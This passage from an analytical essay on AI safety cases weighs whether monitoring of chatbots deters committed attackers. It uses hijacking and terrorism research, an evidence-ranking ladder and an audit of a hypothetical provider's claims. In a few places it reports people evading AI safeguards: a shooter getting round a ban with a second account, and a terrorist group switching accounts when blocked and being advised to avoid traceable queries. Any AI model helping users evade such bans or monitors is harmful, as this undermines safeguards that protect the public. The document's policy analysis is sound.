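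The black-market price of a jailbreak is harder still to interpret. Fear of detection should lower the price if it reduces demand from buyers, but raise it if it reduces supply from sellers. The price would also rise if filters improved or if the developer bought jailbreaks itself, as the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case does when jailbreaks become cheap enough for a novice. The number of sales would be more informative, if researchers could count them.

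The remaining option is expert judgement, which already supplies most of the inputs to the uplift model. An organiser could ask each expert separately how many of 20 weapons projects would go ahead with and without monitoring, and what the people deterred would do instead. The organiser should publish every answer, because an average can hide wide disagreement. If five experts estimate that monitoring deters 0%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 60% of projects, the mean is 23% and the median is 10%, but both figures summarise opinions and don't measure attackers' behaviour. The organiser could also ask the experts to predict the result of an experiment on deterring fraud before anyone sees it. Experts who predicted badly would deserve less weight, although accuracy on fraud doesn't guarantee accuracy on weapons.

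Expert elicitation can organise what is known about committed offenders but can't add to it, because experts have the same gap in their information as everyone else. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, note that the likelihood of malicious use depends on people's skills, resources and intentions, which are hard to determine. They also warn of selection effects in observing behaviour that people are trying to keep secret.

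### Hijackers and bombers

Hijacking is one of the few severe crimes with enough cases to test whether committed offenders respond to risk as other people do. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) studied 828 hijacking attempts before 1986. They estimated how several policies changed the rate of new attempts. These policies included the metal detectors and airport policing that the United States introduced in early 1973 and other countries then copied. The percentages below are converted from their published coefficients.

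| | Terrorist hijackings | Other hijackings |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts analysed | 123 | 700 |
| Change after the 1973 measures | 47% fall | 63% fall |
| 95% confidence interval | 76% fall to 17% rise | 47% to 74% fall |

The best estimate is that terrorist hijackings fell by nearly half after the policies, but 123 cases are too few to distinguish that from no change. Dugan and colleagues' conclusion that the policies had no impact on terrorist hijackings is therefore too strong. The difference between terrorist and other hijackings could easily be due to chance, and the researchers describe it as only weak support for the idea that terrorists respond less. An earlier policy of tighter screening was followed by the opposite pattern, a 64% fall in terrorist hijackings and a 2% fall in others, though neither fall was significant.

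Taken at face value, the 1973 figures are consistent with terrorists having responded almost one and a half times as strongly as other hijackers, or with a slight rise in terrorist hijackings. If the same range applied to the 11% fall among fraudsters, the effect on committed attackers could be anything from a 16% fall to a 2% rise. Deterrence also doesn't account for all of the fall in hijackings, because the data exclude anyone whom guards stopped at the airport's security gates.

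CrimeSolutions summarises a review in which Cynthia Lum and two co-authors examined five studies of airport security. The measures prevented about six hijackings per period, but other terrorist acts, such as bombings and hostage-taking, rose by about seven, apparently because some of the attackers chose other methods. The combined change was not significant.

Stutzer and Zehnder (2011), in *Is Camera Surveillance an Effective Measure of Counterterrorism?*, expect cameras to deter terrorists less than other criminals, partly because terrorists have more alternatives. They also suggest that a filmed target may attract someone who wants publicity. They knew of no study that had tested either idea. The argument about alternatives applies very well to private chats with an AI, though the one about publicity hardly does.

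Terrorists' own accounts suggest that they think about getting caught. Gill, Marchment and colleagues (2020), in *Terrorist Decision Making in the Context of Risk*, conclude that terrorists of many ideologies continuously weigh security and risk. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, illustrates this with examples from more than 80 autobiographies. Gerry Bradley of the IRA recalled that his unit regularly cancelled operations because of a surveillance helicopter. Michael Stone, a loyalist gunman in Northern Ireland, gave up a plan to kill a politician at home because of the cameras and sensors there, and chose the man's constituency clinic instead. He later attacked a crowded funeral even though he put the odds at 60:40 or worse against him.

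These memoirs are good evidence that security affects where and when committed people attack, but poor evidence of how many people it stops, because someone who abandoned terrorism at the planning stage is unlikely to write a memoir about it. They also support watching for small offences. Ann Hansen, a former anarchist, wrote that getting away with minor crimes had made her feel relaxed on missions. This fits the finding that young offenders lower their estimate of the risk each time they escape arrest.

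*Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) found that suicide bombers responded to penalties on their families, even though they should be the hardest people to deter because nobody can punish them afterwards. Between 2000 and 2005, the Israeli army demolished the homes of Palestinian suicide attackers and of people it suspected of involvement in attacks. The paper compared changes over time across districts. A one-standard-deviation increase in these punitive demolitions reduced the number of suicide attackers from an average district by 11.7% over the following month. A similar increase in demolitions unrelated to anything the residents had done raised the number by 48.7%, although the data on these demolitions covered only two years.

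The fall may not be entirely due to attackers changing their minds. Israeli officials cited cases in which relatives contacted the army to stop an attack and save the house. Human rights organisations argue that the policy punishes innocent people and is a war crime, so it isn't a model for providers. The study is a counterexample to the claim that people willing to die don't respond to consequences at all. Untargeted demolitions had the opposite effect, which is a reason not to assume that harsher measures always deter more.

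### Fear of exposure

Someone who expects to die in an attack has little reason to fear prison but strong reason to fear being stopped. Monitoring could therefore deter a committed attacker from using a chatbot even when the threat of punishment would not.

In some known cases, people used chatbots despite the monitoring. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the attacker, who killed eight people and then herself, had got around a ban. The German broadcaster DW lists attacks and foiled plots involving AI in countries including the United States, Israel, Finland and France.

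The most detailed evidence comes from Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian terrorist group Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that they described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots for help with explosives, tactics and reviews of past attacks. Specialist units managed accounts on several platforms, and trained users switched accounts if one was blocked or became risky to use. They evidently noticed the risk, but responded by changing accounts rather than changing what they asked for. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* adds that most of this use dates from 2024 and that AI companies say their safeguards have improved a lot since. An armed group in territory the police barely reach also has less to fear from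 exposure than a lone plotter in London.

Other extremists advise caution. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, notes that a media outlet supporting Islamic State issued a guide in 2023 to using AI tools while protecting privacy. According to Harici's *ISIL orders supporters to master AI as a religious obligation*, more recent guidance in the group's magazine tells followers not to give chatbots personal data that could be "traced back to us" or ask security-sensitive questions. An earlier issue recommended a privacy-focused assistant for sensitive questions. This guidance is direct evidence that fear of exposure shapes what committed people are told to do, but it doesn't show that they obey, and the advice to use a privacy-focused assistant is an example of displacement.

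A simple calculation shows when such a person would avoid a monitored model. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of success with a monitored model if nobody notices the plot, 3% with a weaker open-weight model and 1% without AI. If e is the chance of exposure that the attacker expects, and exposure always stops the plot, an attacker who cares only about success will use the monitored model when:

5% × (1 − e) > chance of success with the best alternative

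The attacker avoids the monitored model once e is above 40% if the open-weight model is available, but only once e is above 80% if it isn't. Monitoring is therefore least likely to deter people from using models that are far better than any alternative, which are the models that matter most in safety cases.

Whether deterring an attacker reduces the danger depends on the real chance of exposure, which can differ from the chance the attacker expects.

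| Real chance of exposure | Success if the attacker stays | Success with the open-weight model | Effect of frightening the attacker away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 3% | Less risk |
| 40% | 3% | 3% | No change |
| 70% | 1.5% | 3% | More risk |

A provider whose monitoring is weak but feared would do well to deter this person, while one with excellent monitoring would do better to catch them. The table also holds only if someone acts on what the monitoring finds, and in the Tumbler Ridge case nobody at OpenAI told the police before the attack.

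### A ladder for the evidence

In the 1990s, Lawrence Sherman and colleagues at the University of Maryland devised the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale to rank evaluations of crime prevention. It runs from 1, a simple correlation, to 5, a randomised experiment. Reviewers often require at least level 3, a comparison of changes in a treated group with changes in a similar untreated one.

The table below adapts the scale to AI monitoring. It adds a level at the bottom for enforcement records, which aren't an evaluation, and one at the top for replication and displacement. The last column is a judgement about how much deterrence a safety case may include in its main risk estimate for the kind of misuse studied.

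| Rung | Evidence | What a safety case may say | Deterrence in the main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Counts of flags, bans and police referrals | Monitoring finds some misuse | Zero |
| 1 | Monitored and unmonitored users compared at one time | The two groups differ | Zero |
| 2 | Misuse before and after a change, with the same detector | Misuse fell at about the time of the change | Zero |
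| 3 | The same, with a comparison group | Monitoring probably reduced misuse on this service | Zero, with the estimate reported separately |
| 4 | Many groups with different starting dates, bans separated out and users' beliefs measured | Deterrence probably explains part of the fall | Zero, with the estimate reported separately |
| 5 | A randomised trial that includes a neutral message | This message deterred these users from this misuse on this service | The lower confidence limit, minus an allowance for displacement |
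| 6 | At least two such trials, with displacement measured | Deterrence reduced this misuse overall | The lower confidence limit, after subtracting displaced harm |

This standard is stricter than the one criminologists usually apply, because a company that wrongly believes its monitoring deters weapons projects may release a model it should have held back, whereas a town that is wrong about its cameras has wasted some money. The strictness matters most at rungs 3 and 4, which depend on parallel trends.

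If a provider changes its detector halfway through a before-and-after study, the study drops to rung 0. The ladder ranks studies by how well they were done, not by how widely their results apply, so a provider that applies a rung 6 result about fraud to weapons has to justify that step separately. AISI advises developers to have third parties gather or assess the evidence for their safeguards. That would be especially useful here because the provider chooses both the study and the comparison.

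### Auditing a claim

Suppose a provider publishes this statement in December:

> Since we strengthened monitoring in January, we have banned 4,000 accounts. Requests for help with biological weapons have fallen by 40%. In a randomised trial, a warning cut repeat fraud attempts by 20%. No attack has involved our model. We estimate that monitoring deters 40% of would-be attackers.

An auditor with access to the provider's records might reach the following conclusions.

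| Claim | What the auditor finds | Rung | What the provider could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 bans | These accounts broke the rules despite the monitoring | 0 | "We closed 4,000 accounts" |
| Weapons requests down 40% | Confirmed requests fell from 50 to 30, but the detector changed in January; one detector run over both periods finds 45 and 36 | 2 | "Requests fell by about 20%, which could be chance" |
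| Repeat fraud down 20% | The rate was 30% with no message, 27% with a reminder of the rules and 24% with a threat as well | 5 | "The threat deterred about 11% of people we had already caught once" |
| No attacks | Nobody has linked an attack to the model in one year | 0 | "We know of no attack" |
| 40% of attackers deterred | No evidence about attackers | None | Nothing |

The 95% confidence interval for the corrected fall in weapons requests runs from a 48% fall to a 24% rise, so the provider can't be sure that requests fell. The claim about attacks is also weaker than it sounds, because a provider may not learn of an attack that involved its model. DW notes that security agencies often don't release details of how suspects used AI.

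The 40% figure is for requests, but the last claim applies it to attackers, which assumes that everyone who asked about a biological weapon meant to build one. The auditor should delete the claim. The fraud trial is sound, but its lower confidence limit is only 3%, and it provides no evidence about people who set out to kill.

### What the number does to the risk estimate

In the earlier uplift model example, which assumed 20 weapons projects a year, the safeguarded assistant added 0.3 expected successes a year. The next table shows how that figure changes with the share of projects that monitoring deters. The measured value in the table is the trial's best estimate for fraud, which is a generous assumption.

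| Share deterred | Successes added if deterred people carry on without AI | Successes added if they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Measured for fraud, 11% | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Hoped for, 40% | 0.18 | 0.10 |

If the provider's limit is 0.20 added successes a year, it may release the model only if it assumes the hoped-for value, so the whole decision depends on the one line of the statement that had no supporting evidence.

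The provider can show this by reporting a break-even value, the smallest share of projects that monitoring would have to deter for the model to meet the limit. In this example, the break-even value is 20% if everyone deterred gives up and 33% if they all carry on without AI. Readers can then compare those figures with the evidence, even if they disagree about the true share.

### Whether to assume zero

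The main argument for assuming zero deterrence by default is that overestimating deterrence is worse than underestimating it. If a provider assumes zero and monitoring does deter some attackers, it has spent more than necessary on other safeguards or delayed a release. If it assumes 40% and the truth is zero, it has accepted two-thirds more risk than it thought, 0.30 added successes instead of 0.18. The provider also has a commercial interest in a high estimate, and the shortage of data makes it easy to choose one. A default of zero removes that temptation and requires the provider, which holds the records, to prove any deterrence it claims.

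Critics of this default can fairly reply that nobody believes the effect is exactly zero. The memoirs and the extremist guides show that committed people think about exposure, and the best estimate was a large fall in terrorist hijackings. Cautious assumptions also compound. If a safety case multiplies five inputs that are each double their true value, its risk estimate is 32 times too high. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and needlessly burdening companies.

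Valuing deterrence at zero also creates a practical problem, because a company under pressure will tend to cut whatever earns no credit in its safety case. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had no reason to consider lost deterrence when it lowered the priority of its offline monitoring. If that monitoring had been deterring people, the loss would not have appeared in any record.

This objection is serious, but it is mostly about budgets, and a company can use different estimates of deterrence for different decisions. It should assume zero deterrence when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, because it needs confidence that the risk is below the limit. For decisions about how much to spend on monitoring, it should use its best estimate of deterrence, even if that is only a plausible guess. The safety case can also count benefits of monitoring that the company can test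 directly, such as how quickly it finds a new jailbreak or how reliably it keeps a banned user out.

The deterrent effect could also be negative, because monitoring can make attackers harder to catch, so a careful safety case would test a value below zero. If fear of detection led people to hide their requests well enough to raise each project's chance of success from 2.5% to 2.75%, the assistant would add 0.35 successes a year instead of 0.30. A model that meets the limit at zero but fails it at that negative value has very little margin for error.
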